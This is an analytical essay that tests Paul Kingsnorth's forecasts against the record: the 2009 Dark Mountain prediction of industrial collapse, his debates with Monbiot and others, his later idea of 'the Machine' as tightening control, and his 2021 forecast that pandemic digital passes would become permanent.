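# Paul Kingsnorth's forecasts: from industrial collapse to the triumph of the Machine

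## Paul Kingsnorth and the 2009 forecast of industrial collapse

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist, poet and essayist who has spent most of his career writing about where industrial society is heading. He came to the subject as an environmentalist, taking part in the British road protests of the 1990s and then working at *The Ecologist*, a green magazine, where he rose to deputy editor. Kingsnorth (2009), in *Edward Goldsmith, 1928*, thanked the campaigner Edward Goldsmith for giving him his break there. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine, a writer and former BBC journalist, founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists who no longer believed that industrial society could save itself. Kingsnorth writes in *Occasionally Asked Questions*, a page on his website, that he ran the project until 2017 and entered the Eastern Orthodox Church in January 2021, after five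 years of Zen Buddhism and an interest in Wicca. He now lives in the west of Ireland.

The terms "collapse" and "the Machine" recur in Kingsnorth's forecasts. In 2009 he forecast collapse, meaning the failure of industrial society's economy and institutions. Collapse can come suddenly or take generations, and much of the argument over his early work is about how fast he expected it to happen. His main subject later became the Machine, his name for the merged power of technology, state and corporation, and for the drive to control that he sees behind it. Kingsnorth pointed out in *The Poet & The Machine* that the Welsh priest and poet R. S. Thomas had used the same word for the onward march of industrial civilisation.

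### The manifesto

Hine (2018), in *The Dark Mountain Project*, recalled that he and Kingsnorth wrote their manifesto in the autumn of 2008, during the financial crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed that September, and governments were spending enormous sums to keep other banks open. In *Uncivilisation*, a later note on the manifesto of the same name, Kingsnorth recalled that he barely knew Hine at the time and that they published it themselves through online crowdfunding.

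Kingsnorth and Hine (2009), in *The Dark Mountain Manifesto*, forecast the fall of the global economy and the consumer democracy that had spread with it, which they called a crumbling empire. They pictured the economy as a machine that was already "stuttering" while its engineers panicked, and they wondered whether the engineers had ever controlled it. They saw an ecological problem beneath the financial one. In their account, industrial society rests first on coal, oil and gas, then on factory farms, cleared forests and trawled seabeds. They argued that the economy will keep consuming these supports because it needs permanent growth, and that climate change is the clearest sign of this conflict.

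Kingsnorth and Hine's most distinctive claim was that a civilisation rests on little more than people's belief in its values, its law, its currency and above all its future. Once that belief starts to crumble, they wrote, collapse may become unstoppable. In a bank run, for example, depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. Kingsnorth and Hine extended this pattern to whole societies, mostly by analogy with earlier empires. The events of autumn 2008 give their idea some support, because confidence did vanish within days. But 2008 also provides a counterexample, because governments then guaranteed deposits and the runs stopped. Kingsnorth and Hine read those rescues as a sign of panic and did not consider that the rescues might work.

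They thought the most important belief was the myth of progress, which holds that each generation will live better than the one before. They called it the engine of industrial civilisation and compared it to the Romans' faith in their prowess as warriors. Without it, they argued, people could not sustain the effort that such a society demands. They also argued that their contemporaries worked longer hours with less security and were already losing this belief, so by their own theory the fall had begun.

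The manifesto gives no date for collapse, but it often uses the present tense. Kingsnorth and Hine wrote that economic and ecological collapse were unfolding before their readers, and that a whole way of living was "already passing into history". A reader in 2009 could fairly have taken this to mean a timescale of years rather than centuries.

### The exchange with George Monbiot

Soon after the manifesto went online, Kingsnorth debated it with his friend George Monbiot, an environmental columnist at the *Guardian*. *Should We Seek to Save Industrial Civilisation?* (Monbiot and Kingsnorth, 2009) contains three letters from each of them, which the newspaper ran in mid-August. The debate drew more than 500 comments, according to Resilience's *Deep thought* (2009), a digest of environmental news.

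Kingsnorth opened with a set of graphs on his desk covering 1750 to 2000: human population, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, exploitation of fisheries, destruction of tropical forest, paper consumption, motor vehicles, water use, species extinctions and world GDP. All nine rose gradually until around 1950 and then steeply. He inferred from their similar shape that they had a common cause, a "rapacious human economy". The steepness led him to expect a serious crash, which he thought it was too late to stop.

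The graphs are better evidence for the common cause than for the crash. On a finite planet, a steeply rising line must eventually level off or fall, but its shape does not show when this will happen or how severe the effects will be. Kingsnorth's forecast therefore also depends on his claim that the economic system "cannot be tamed without collapsing", because it relies on growth to function. If that is true, growth cannot level off safely, because continuing it wrecks the biosphere and ending it wrecks the economy. He added that most people in rich countries would not give up their cars or holidays without a fight.

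Monbiot contested little of this. He admitted that he was increasingly gloomy about avoiding the crash. He wanted a steady-state economy, one that stops growing without failing, but conceded that the chances of getting it were small. However, he rejected the idea that any good could come of collapse, for three reasons. Humans are tough, so they would survive and damage the biosphere again. Psychopaths take over when civilisations collapse, so the survivors would live under people who seize the remaining resources by force. And people seldom learn from others' mistakes, so nobody would be wiser afterwards. Monbiot also detected something close to a yearning for apocalypse in his friend's writing.

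Kingsnorth denied it. He replied that Monbiot could imagine only two futures, a greener copy of the present or the dead world of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. Kingsnorth instead expected what the American writer John Michael Greer calls a "long descent", a series of crises that would bring industrial culture to an end over time, and he hoped for a managed retreat to a saner world. Greer's *facing deindustrial age*, an extract from the book Kingsnorth was citing, describes a gradual decline over several centuries. Greer dismissed the notion that civilisation will collapse overnight and thought people who stockpile gold and rifles were preparing for the wrong event.

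Monbiot then asked how many people the world could feed without fossil fuels or an equivalent investment in other energy. He suggested two billion or perhaps one, which would mean several billion deaths, and objected that Kingsnorth was telling everyone not to be afraid. Kingsnorth did not give a number. He called the choice false because he considered the reformed status quo that Monbiot preferred a fantasy, and he asked what either of them could actually do. In his last letter, he wrote that his own task was to help people create new myths and think about how to live through "a hard century". Monbiot returned to the unanswered question in his final reply, calling the long descent a euphemism for a mass cull.

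Kingsnorth was franker outside the letters, in a piece he wrote on the day of the exchange, which jdaviescoates (2009) reposted on the site United Diversity as *Observations on apocalypse*. He conceded that billions of deaths could be the outcome, and argued that pursuing growth was just as likely to cause them. He also listed what he would do if he believed in grand plans: a voluntary economic contraction in rich countries, a global cap on carbon emissions and a smaller population by choice. He thought none of it would work because nobody was listening, and that people would chase growth until it was no longer possible.

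Greer replied to both men in *A Terrible Ambivalence* (Resilience, 2009) and mostly sided with Kingsnorth, because he considered collapse unavoidable. But even he found this part of Kingsnorth's case weak, and it troubled him that Kingsnorth evaded the human toll. He guessed that two billion survivors was too optimistic by a factor of four, which leaves about 500 million. Greer also thought both men were promising a better future when none was available.

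Neither debater worked through how much the speed of the decline matters. The world had about 6.9 billion people in 2009. If that number fell to two billion in a decade, the cause could only be mass death. The same fall over a century would require the population to shrink by about 1.2% a year, and over three centuries by about 0.4% a year, which is close to Japan's current rate of decline from low birth rates. So Kingsnorth could have argued that a descent as slow as Greer's need not mean the catastrophe Monbiot described, but he did not. Such a descent might still involve a catastrophe, because Greer expected the decline to come in violent steps.

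Monbiot also accused Kingsnorth of giving up. Hine later answered with Greer's distinction between a problem, which has a solution, and a predicament, which has only better and worse responses. He listed responses he thought worthwhile, such as preserving knowledge that might not survive the coming decades and mourning lost species and languages. This answers the accusation of doing nothing, but it does not show that industrial society's trouble is a predicament, which is what Monbiot disputed.

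### John Gray on what follows a breakdown

The philosopher John Gray reviewed the manifesto for the *New Statesman*, in an article that Common Dreams reposted. He agreed with Kingsnorth and Hine that modern civilisation is precarious and that progress is a myth, but he rejected the hope he thought they placed in civilisation's fall. He wrote that social collapse gives free rein to "the most psychopathic and predatory among us".

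Gray pointed to Russia, China and much of Europe between the world wars, where society broke down completely and no gentler one emerged. Power went to Lenin and Stalin, Mao, and Hitler, who promised to restore order. Gray expected an ecological breakdown to go the same way, with states using far better weapons to fight over the last oil, water and farmland. He also argued that *Uncivilisation* misreads Joseph Conrad, whom it quotes on the fragility of civilised life. Conrad had seen King Leopold's Congo, and he concluded that people must defend civilisation despite its flaws.

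This is an objection to welcoming collapse rather than to the forecast itself. Gray even wrote that an environmental crisis "cannot now be avoided". Kingsnorth and Hine had also seen some of the danger, warning that extremists were moving in and that something "with a dark heart" could replace ordinary politics. Gray's historical examples do weaken their account of the kind of society to expect, because in those cases the state came back stronger and more brutal than before. Dark Mountain's picture of small, rooted communities finding their way after the fall has little room for such a state, and Kingsnorth himself later gave far more weight to the tightening of control.

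### The forecast against the record

World output shrank in 2009, the year of Kingsnorth's forecast. It then grew every year until 2020, when the pandemic cut it by about 3%, and it had more than recovered by the end of 2021. By 2024 the world economy was about 50% larger than in 2009, after inflation. Population rose from about 6.9 billion to more than 8 billion over the same period. Carbon dioxide in the air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii averaged about 388 parts per million in 2009 and about 425 in 2024.

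Kingsnorth expected these trends to bring down the economy soon, and so far they have not. Governments revived the economy, which he and Hine had described as a machine stuttering in 2008, with measures that the two men saw as desperate. Kingsnorth was right, however, about the trends themselves. He told Monbiot that the lines on his graphs would keep climbing and that nobody would stop them, and these three have kept climbing.

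Population is a partial exception. It is still growing, but more slowly than in 2009, because birth rates have fallen across most of the world. Kingsnorth's reading of the graphs left out the possibility that growth could slow without a crash.

The manifesto's ecological statistics vary in quality:

- **Mammals.** Kingsnorth and Hine wrote that a quarter of the world's mammals faced "imminent extinction". The proportion matches the Red List, the inventory of species at risk that the International Union for Conservation of Nature maintains, and it has changed little since. The word "imminent" is wrong. The Red List's threatened group includes species that it rates only as vulnerable, whose risk may play out over many decades.
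- **Fish.** They put 75% of fish stocks on the verge of collapse. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did publish totals of about that size in the 2000s, but most of the stocks in them were ones that fleets were fishing at the sustainable maximum. It classed about 30% as overfished in 2009. The share has since passed a third, so the situation is worse than it was and still far from the manifesto's claim.
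- **Resource use.** They reported that humanity consumed 25% more than the Earth could replace, and that the excess would reach 80% by mid-century. In 2025 the Global Footprint Network, which produces the best-known estimate of this kind, already put it at about 80%. Part of that jump comes from changes in method, since the network recalculates past years as well, and so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

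Nine months after the debate, Monbiot (2010) forecast in *Money's Hunger* that industrial civilisation would collapse at some point, but not in this century and perhaps not in the next. This was a marked change of tone, since he had written of its "likely collapse" the previous August. He argued that industry is more resilient than Dark Mountain supposed, especially in finding fuel, and feared that it would ruin the biosphere long before it collapsed. In his view, waiting for collapse would therefore mean giving up everything that greens want to protect.

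Monbiot was disputing a set of dates from Greer, who had written the opening essay of Dark Mountain's first book. By Monbiot's account, Greer held that conventional oil had peaked in 2005 and that gas would peak by 2030 and coal by 2040. Monbiot called the coal date "hogwash". The oil date has held up fairly well, since output from conventional wells has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s. But it mattered little, because American drillers learned to extract oil from shale and total world supply kept rising. Monbiot's own guess that oil might decline within a few years did not come true either. Gas and coal consumption both reached record highs in 2024, and Greer's dates for their peaks have not yet arrived.

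Monbiot also misjudged the technology. He expected underground coal gasification, which burns coal in the seam and collects the gas, to multiply Britain's usable reserves. It never became a British industry, and the country closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 with plenty of coal still in the ground. If world coal use peaks before 2040, it may well be because cheaper power replaced it. Greer's date would then be right, but the peak would have none of the consequences he predicted.

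The years since 2009 fit Monbiot's forecast better than the manifesto's. They cannot settle the longer-term question, because Monbiot's forecast has more than seventy years to run and Greer's has centuries. Greer's is also particularly hard to disprove. Another of his essays, Resilience's *A Pink Slip for the Progress Fairy* (2014), argues that civilisations take one to three centuries on average to fall, and that most go through three and a half rounds of crisis and recovery. He counted 1914 to 1954 as industrial civilisation's first crisis and the decades since as its first recovery. Under this scheme, a long boom should precede the second crisis, so growth since 2009 is not evidence against it.

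Greer was a little more specific, in that he expected a new crisis before the end of the 2010s. The pandemic arrived at about that time. But he had also written that a poorly handled crisis permanently removes part of normal life, and world output passed its earlier peak within about two years of both the 2008 crash and the 2020 slump. A descent should at some stage include a recovery that falls short of the previous high. The world economy has not yet had such a recovery, which would be the first real evidence for Greer and for Kingsnorth, who borrowed from him.

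Kingsnorth assessed the forecast himself in December 2021, in an essay mainly about covid. He wrote that he and Hine had claimed that their culture was telling the wrong story about the world and that the story was leading it to the edge of a cliff. He thought this claim "has been borne out since". It is narrower than the claim in the manifesto, which said that the fall was coming and the collapse was under way. A society can stand at the edge of a cliff for a very long time, so the absence of a collapse would not show the later description to be false.

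He went on to date the loss of belief, but the dates fit his theory poorly. He wrote that progress "hit the buffers" in the second half of the twentieth century, after Auschwitz and Hiroshima, and he suspected that many people had finally recognised this during the decade before 2021. In 2009 he and Hine had argued that industrial society could not sustain its efforts without that belief. Yet world output grew in each of the ten years before the pandemic. Either losing faith in progress does less damage than they supposed, or the damage takes much longer to appear.

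## How technological control entered the forecast, 2010 to 2021

Kingsnorth continued to expect collapse throughout the 2010s, while writing more and more about technology as a way of controlling people. For most of the decade, only his emphasis changed. His theory changed in late 2021, when he connected the two subjects by arguing that a society in decline tightens its control over people in order to keep going.

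### A civilisation that lasts too long

In the spring of 2012 Kingsnorth debated his outlook by email with Wen Stephenson, an American journalist and climate activist. The full exchange appeared as Stephenson's *Hope in Age of Collapse* (2012) on the blog of Thoreau Farm in Massachusetts, and Grist ran a shortened version as *I withdraw a talk with climate defeatist Paul Kingsnorth*. In response to Kingsnorth's view that people were entering "an age of massive disruption" and had to live through it as best they could, Stephenson asked why political effort and engineering could not help them do so.

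Kingsnorth answered that politics is the process of keeping the Machine moving. In his view, climate campaigners were trying to save the comfortable world they had grown used to, not the planet or even humanity, which would probably survive in much smaller numbers. "Massive disruption" is a vaguer forecast than the manifesto's, because a deep recession, a war or a pandemic would each fit it.

He also said that his greatest fear, ahead of climate change or power cuts, was that people would keep industrial civilisation going "long enough to take everything down with it". Monbiot had raised the same fear as an objection to Dark Mountain two years earlier. In *The Death of Birth*, a piece from his Dark Mountain years, Kingsnorth described a race that everyone has joined and nobody can leave, and thought it might be "even worse than a crash". In 2009 he had asked how people would live once the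 system failed, and now he also worried that it might not fail soon enough.

Stephenson suspected Kingsnorth of welcoming collapse, as Monbiot had. Kingsnorth had denied the charge in 2009, but this time he admitted to an "occasional sneaking desire for it all to come crashing down". Stephenson argued that deep emissions cuts and local preparation could prevent suffering in the second half of the century for countless people who had done nothing to cause the problem. Kingsnorth replied that the last thing the world needed was more humanitarians, because other species were at stake too. That explains his priorities but does not answer Stephenson's argument. Warming does more harm the further it goes, so a climate movement that fails to stop it can still reduce the damage to other species as well as to people.

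### Technical fixes and the progress trap

Kingsnorth made his fullest forecast of 2012 in the essay *Dark Ecology*. He bet that the near future would bring an economic and social collapse, already under way, that "may take decades or longer to play out", and a wave of green technologies that their promoters would present as solutions. He called this wave a doomed attempt to prevent the collapse.

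He expected these technologies to come from people he called neo-environmentalists, who favour nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, geoengineering and putting a price on nature. His main example was Peter Kareiva, then chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation charity. Kareiva argued that nature is resilient and that conservation should serve people. Kingsnorth agreed with the neo-environmentalists that small-scale methods could not support nine billion people who all wanted middle-class lives, and that green groups often exaggerated. He predicted that the old green movement would probably collapse within a few years, and that the neo-environmentalists would win in the short term but fail in the long term.

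He took his main argument for their failure from the Canadian writer Ronald Wright, who coined the term "progress trap" for an improvement that turns out, too late, to be a backward step. Wright's earliest example is Stone Age hunting, in which better techniques brought more meat and therefore more children, and the larger number of hunters then killed off the game they lived on. Kingsnorth wrote that people took up farming because they had to, and that the first farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunters before them.

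He saw the same sequence in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and pesticides between the 1940s and the 1970s. It may have fed a billion people, but the world then had to keep feeding them and their children, with poorer soil and fewer crop varieties. GM crops were the proposed remedy. Kingsnorth was willing to bet that in forty years people would be promoting another technology to repair the damage from GM crops. He compared progress to a ratchet because each fix makes society larger, more complex and harder to leave.

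The Green Revolution fits this pattern less well than prehistoric hunting does. Better-fed families did not keep having more children, and the growth rate of the world's population has fallen by more than half since its peak of about 2% a year in the 1960s. Fixes also differ in how serious the problems they cause are. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to substitutes that proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, as Kingsnorth's ratchet would predict, but the ozone layer is recovering, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down the substitutes too. A chain of fixes ends in collapse only if the problems grow faster than people's ability to deal with them. Kingsnorth gave examples of new problems but no evidence that they grow this fast.

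His short-term forecast was about half right. Green policy came to centre on clean technology, and the world had roughly twenty times as much solar capacity in 2024 as in 2012. But the old movement did not fall apart. The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion brought it large new crowds in 2018 and 2019. "Doomed" also looks too strong. Estimates of warming by 2100 under current policies have fallen from nearly 4°C in the early 2010s to a little under 3°C, which is still dangerous.

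The theme of control enters the essay with Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with parcel bombs. Kingsnorth was reading his collected writings, which start from four premises:

1. Technological progress is leading to disaster.
2. Only the collapse of technological civilisation can avert it.
3. The political left is that civilisation's first line of defence.
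4. A revolutionary movement should set out to destroy it.

Kingsnorth worried that he had trouble finding good arguments against any of the four. He rejected Kaczynski's bombings, and listed them among the things that waste a person's time. He took from Kaczynski the argument, which he also found in the philosopher Ivan Illich, that advanced technologies take away people's control of their tools and make them dependent on organisations. Kaczynski's life seemed to show that nobody can opt out. He had moved to a cabin in Montana to escape, and one summer he found a new road through his favourite wild place.

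Kingsnorth then quoted the wilderness writer Edward Abbey, who foresaw a computer-directed and thoroughly policed society, "a technocratic despotism - perhaps benevolent, perhaps not". Abbey reasoned that the power to dominate nature becomes a power to dominate people. Kingsnorth wrote that if he had to choose, he would choose Abbey's view of the future over Kareiva's.

The essay contains both dangers, but Kingsnorth did not connect them. Kaczynski had treated them as alternatives in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), where the system either breaks down or survives and turns people into cogs. Kingsnorth's own forecast for the near future did not include a police state. In 2012 he still saw collapse as the way out of the Machine, because he thought that only "some kind of reset", a fall to a simpler level of civilisation, could break the cycle of traps.

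### When to refuse a technology

In April 2012 Google announced Project Glass, glasses that would display messages, directions and other information in front of the wearer's eyes. Kingsnorth responded with a three-part essay, "The Barcode Moment", and Resilience reprinted its opening that May.

The title goes back to his schooldays. An evangelical teacher told the class that every barcode contains the number 666, the mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation, without which nobody will be able to buy or sell. The teacher was convinced that within a few decades people would carry some version of the barcode in or on their bodies. The claim about 666 is wrong, because the bars said to represent sixes only mark the start, middle and end of the code. But the teenage Kingsnorth liked the moral simplicity of the idea that one day everyone would have to take the mark or refuse it, and he would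 refuse. He called this the barcode moment, when "the grey areas fall away". As an adult he believed it would never come, until he saw Google's glasses.

Kingsnorth objected that a corporation would supply the lens through which people saw the world, explain the world to them as consumers, and sell them bits of it. Wearers, he argued, would no longer need to deal with their surroundings or other living creatures.

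Anyone who expects control to arrive through things that people buy may never find an obvious place to stop buying them, because each device is useful and only slightly more intrusive than the last. Kingsnorth, for example, wrote in *Dark Ecology* that he had got rid of his television and avoided smartphones, e-readers and satnavs, but was writing on a laptop with a broadband connection.

Google Glass did not bring the barcode moment. Google began selling it to early users for $1,500 in 2013, but many people disliked the idea that strangers might be filming them, and the company stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015. More discreet smart glasses now sell in the millions, but nobody needs a pair to shop or travel. In the passage from Revelation, by contrast, refusing the mark shuts a person out of ordinary life. The prospect of such exclusion was also why vaccine passes alarmed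 Kingsnorth in 2021.

### Collapse and machine rule in *Alexandria*

Kingsnorth kept writing about both dangers. Transition Culture's *Paul Kingsnorth on living with climate change* (2014) opens with his description of the British floods of early 2014 as the start of "a gradual, messy, winding-down" of everything people had thought they were entitled to. In the New Statesman's *New Times*, he called Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) a religious text. Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, looks forward to technology as a living force that controls human destiny.

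In the summer of 2019, Kingsnorth looked back over Dark Mountain's first decade with Charlotte Du Cann, by then a director of the project, in *The Earth Does Not Speak in Prose*. He told her that much of the manifesto, including its claim that nobody could stop the collapse, had become widely accepted, and he cited newspaper coverage and the name of Extinction Rebellion. The name is a weak example because Extinction Rebellion was demanding net-zero emissions by 2025, which makes sense only if people can still prevent the worst.

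He had just finished *Alexandria* (2020), the last novel of a trilogy. According to Mere Orthodoxy's *When will the world end?*, each book follows people whose world is ending, and the books are set about a thousand years apart. *The Wake* begins with the Norman Conquest, *Beast* takes place in the present, and *Alexandria* is set in the distant future, long after industrial civilisation has fallen. The climate is hot, and the sea has flooded the fens of eastern England, where a religious order has only a handful of members left.

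In the novel, a machine intelligence called Wayland has outlasted the civilisation that built it. Its envoy, K, invites the survivors to give up their bodies and live on as minds in Alexandria, where they cannot die. K argues, partly on ecological grounds, that humans have always consumed the living world and would stop if they had no bodies. This takes the technical fix to its limit, because it would end the damage people do by removing them from the living world. The members of the order also face a barcode moment, because they must accept or refuse the offer.

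Kingsnorth said he wrote *Alexandria* to explore what language might be like if it came from the land. He told Du Cann that he had enjoyed pushing himself forward a thousand years to "what the world could be like", and he called the book ambitious and possibly insane. The novel is not a forecast, and he did not claim that anyone would upload a mind. But it does show that he could already imagine a future in which civilisation falls and the machine survives.

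When he spoke about the real future, Kingsnorth still expected the Machine to collapse too. In an early 2021 interview written up by UnHerd, he said that nobody could now halt climate change or reform capitalism, and that the global Machine would run until it had consumed everything it could. The article's writer, who shared much of this outlook, thought the fixation on catastrophe was "perhaps as much hope as it is fear", because people who feel trapped by modernity long for a way out. That is a fair reading of Kingsnorth's work up to this point, since in both *Dark Ecology* and the interview, collapse finally ends the Machine's control.

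### Breakdown and clampdown

Later in 2021 he changed his mind about this. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* dates a new phase in his thinking to the Substack newsletter he began that year, and attributes it to his conversion to Orthodox Christianity and to the response to the pandemic, which he thought had exposed forces deep within civilisation. The economy was also faltering. That autumn British filling stations ran out of fuel because there were too few tanker drivers, gas prices soared across Europe and container ships queued outside ports. In "Intermission: The Machine Stops", Kingsnorth forecast breakdown and clampdown together. The title comes from a 1909 story by E. M. Forster in which people depend on a machine for everything and die when it fails.

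The argument is another version of the progress trap, with control as the latest fix. Growth damages the natural systems it depends on. The damage leads to shortages and supply failures, which strain society and wear down trust. Those in charge cannot give up growth, so they manage people and resources more tightly to keep it going. Continued growth then does more damage, which requires even tighter management.

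Kingsnorth still expected decline, but he no longer thought it would free people from the Machine. He now argued that decline strengthens the Machine, at least for a time.

This explanation is clearly better than the manifesto's. It accounts for the bank rescues of 2008 as interventions that keep a damaged system running. It also answers much of John Gray's objection that broken societies tend to produce stronger and more brutal states. British history offers some support. The government issued identity cards in 1939 and began to ration food in 1940, when supplies were under threat. Both measures outlasted the war, but Britain scrapped the cards in 1952 and ended rationing in 1954 as supplies recovered, so control that begins in a shortage need not be permanent.

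China and Lebanon fit the argument less well. China built the most extensive digital surveillance in the world during decades of rapid growth, which suggests that control can come from wealth at least as easily as from decline. In Lebanon, after the financial crash of 2019, the state could supply electricity for only a few hours a day and lost much of its ability to govern. Digital control needs power, equipment and paid officials, and a deep enough breakdown takes these away. The loop is most plausible for rich countries in moderate decline. If the decline went on, control should eventually weaken too, and Kingsnorth's forecast would again resemble Greer's long descent.

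Kingsnorth's formula is easy to confirm when read loosely. Strictly, it predicts both serious disorder and tighter control, which is a bolder forecast than collapse alone. If each has an even chance of appearing over some period, and neither affects the other, the chance of seeing both is one in four, while the chance of seeing at least one is three in four. A reader who accepts either one as confirmation, counting a petrol queue as breakdown or a new identity law as clampdown, will therefore find that the formula seems right most of the time, whether or not the theory is true. On that reading, only a period of growing order and growing freedom would count against it.

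The formula also has no deadline. In *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* (The Spectator, 2026), Mark Cocker noted that some of the prophecies Kingsnorth relies on are more than a century old, and asked how long people must wait before judging such conclusions. Oswald Spengler, for instance, published *The Decline of the West* in 1918.

The loop is easier to test than the slogan. If Kingsnorth is right, control should tighten after shortages, tighten most where the strain is worst, and stay in place once the strain has eased. Kingsnorth (2022) set a date for testing the last point, writing in *Vaccine Moment* that it would be clear in twelve months whether the pandemic's digital controls would fade with the virus or, as he thought more likely, become permanent.

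## The pandemic forecast of permanent digital control

Kingsnorth's twelve months ended in January 2023. By then the governments he had written about had dropped nearly all the controls that frightened him, so he failed his own test. He had also made a longer-term forecast that people would come to need a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official proof of who they are and what they are entitled to. That forecast has not been settled, and parts of it look more likely now than they did in 2023.

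Both forecasts come from *The Vaccine Moment*, three essays that Kingsnorth collected in January 2022. He dated the essays to December 2021, although the first, *The Vaccine Moment, part one* (Kingsnorth, 2021), was online by 26 November. Early in the pandemic he had accepted the official case for lockdowns, masks and vaccines, according to UnHerd (2021). He changed his mind when Austria locked down unvaccinated people and Australian soldiers took infected people and their contacts from communities in the Northern Territory to a quarantine centre.

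The rules also affected Kingsnorth personally, because he had decided against vaccination and Irish pubs and restaurants were admitting customers indoors only with proof of vaccination or recent recovery. He wrote that he would refuse a pass even if someone convinced him that the vaccines worked safely, because he would not accept "the technological segregation of society". He now faced the kind of choice he had imagined in 2012, a barcode moment when everyone would have to take a technology or refuse it.

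### How firmly he worded it

Kingsnorth wrote that by the end of winter people "could" be living under a state that had taken full charge of their bodies and monitored them permanently. The word "could" rules out very little. He committed himself much further in his introduction, where "more likely" puts the chance of permanent controls above half.

He was firmest about what would come afterwards. He wrote that there would be permanent, global health passports, which would merge with digital identity systems and digital currency into a personal wallet. He expected its promoters to present the wallet as an optional convenience, but said it would "soon enough become a basic requirement" for taking part in society, as smartphones and credit cards had. He was equally firm that from the next year everyone in Austria would have a vaccine "forced into them by the state".

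The wording affects how much a failed forecast should count against him. A forecaster who calls events 60% likely should be wrong about four in ten of them. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, which gives a penalty of 0.36 points for a miss at 60% and 0.90 for a miss at 95%. Kingsnorth gave no percentages, but it is fair to count a failed forecast against him much more if he wrote "will" than if he wrote "could".

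### Why he expected the controls to last

Kingsnorth argues that frightened people accept controls they would normally reject, and then get used to them. By the time showing a code at the door of a café has become a habit, governments and companies have built the equipment, and each new variant of the virus gives them a reason to keep it running. In his account, scanning a code might become as ordinary as carrying a driving licence, and anyone who refused would lose access to goods and services.

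Kingsnorth did not think this required a conspiracy. His third essay is about Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Kingsnorth read Schwab's book *COVID-19: The Great Reset*, found almost nothing interesting in it, and concluded that Schwab "is not pulling the strings", because technology was already heading this way. He still used the book as evidence, writing that Schwab was clear that vaccine passports and mandates, among other measures, had changed society permanently. But the book came out in July 2020, before any country had begun vaccinating the general public, so it could not have reported the effects of vaccine passports. Schwab's own forecasts have also proved poor, including one Kingsnorth quoted, that smelling a melon or squeezing a fruit might become a thing of the past.

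His main precedent was the paper passport, which he described as a temporary measure from after the First World War that governments later made permanent on grounds of health or national security. This history is roughly right. People could cross much of Europe without a passport before 1914. Governments introduced checks during the war and kept them, even though delegates at a League of Nations conference in 1920 hoped for a return to free travel. Passports lasted because governments used them to control immigration in peacetime, but Britain's wartime identity cards did not last. An emergency control needs a use after the emergency ends, and Kingsnorth did not show that covid passes had one.

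He pointed instead to signs that officials had wanted such a system before the pandemic. He wrote that vaccine passes for smartphones had been "on the cards since at least 2018" in the European Union. But the European Commission planned only to study a common vaccination card that health services in every member state could read, as a medical record rather than a requirement for entering a restaurant. His other example, a 2019 trial in Bangladesh, fits his argument better, because its backers described immunisation as an opportunity to give people a digital identity.

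### The medical claims

Kingsnorth believed the passes were really about control because the vaccines "do not prevent transmission of the virus". He thought this alone destroyed the case for passes. The Conversation noted during the argument over passes that the vaccines lowered the risk of serious illness but did not fully stop the virus spreading. Partial protection still has some value.

Kingsnorth linked to a news report on an Imperial College London study that followed British households exposed to the Delta variant. The study found that infected people, vaccinated or not, passed the virus to about a quarter of their household contacts, but that vaccinated contacts caught it less often than unvaccinated ones (25% against 38%). Because people who don't catch a virus can't pass it on, a room of vaccinated people was safer than a mixed one, though not free of risk. This advantage shrank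 within months of a dose and was much weaker against the Omicron variant, which became dominant in Europe in the weeks after Kingsnorth wrote.

Passes were also meant to push people into getting vaccinated. Kingsnorth quoted a summary of the official case that included this aim, but he considered only transmission when he argued that passes made little sense for public health. When President Macron announced in July 2021 that French cafés would require a pass, nearly a million people booked vaccination appointments within a day. Kingsnorth would call that coercion, and it was, but using coercion to carry out a health policy doesn't show that health was a pretext.

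Some of his other medical arguments are weaker. He treated high infection rates in well-vaccinated Ireland as evidence that vaccination did not reduce disease. Death rates are a better guide. That autumn Bulgaria, where roughly a quarter of people were vaccinated, had one of the highest covid death rates in the world, far above Ireland's. He also thought covid was nowhere near dangerous enough to justify the controls. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, though people can accept that figure and still think the controls went too far.

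Omicron weakened the medical case for the passes, which made it possible to test Kingsnorth's idea that the virus was a pretext. Governments should then have kept the passes if the aim was to build a system of control, and dropped them if the aim was to fight the virus.

### The twelve-month test

Ireland required certificates for indoor drinking and dining from 26 July 2021 until 22 January 2022, the month Kingsnorth wrote his introduction. England dropped its pass for nightclubs and large events five days later, after using it for six weeks.

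Austria came closer to what he feared. Its lockdown had covered about two million people, roughly a fifth of the population rather than the third that Kingsnorth said the state had "interned", and they could still go out to work, buy food or exercise. The vaccine mandate took effect on 5 February 2022. Adults who refused faced fines of up to €3,600, but the law did not allow forced vaccination. Police checks were due to start in mid-March, but on 9 March the government suspended the law because it judged that Omicron no longer justified such an intrusion on basic rights. Parliament repealed it that summer, and nobody paid a fine. In Germany, which Kingsnorth had also named, parliament voted down a mandate for people over 60 on 7 April.

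The best evidence for what Kingsnorth said could happen comes from Italy. From 15 February 2022, Italians over 50 needed proof of vaccination or recovery to enter their workplace, so this group did need a code to earn a living before the end of winter. Italy began relaxing the rule in late March and stopped requiring passes in most places on 1 May.

China is a harder test of his theory, because it should have been the state most likely to make pandemic controls permanent. Its government had the most elaborate system and the least reason to fear voters. It gave people coloured health codes on their phones, and the colour determined whether they could enter a building or board a train. In December 2022, after rare street protests and as Omicron spread, it abandoned most of these checks and shut its national travel-tracking app.

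A few rules did outlast his deadline. The United States required most foreign air passengers to show proof of vaccination until May 2023. The EU's covid certificate stayed in law until it expired on 30 June 2023, though by then member states had almost stopped asking for it.

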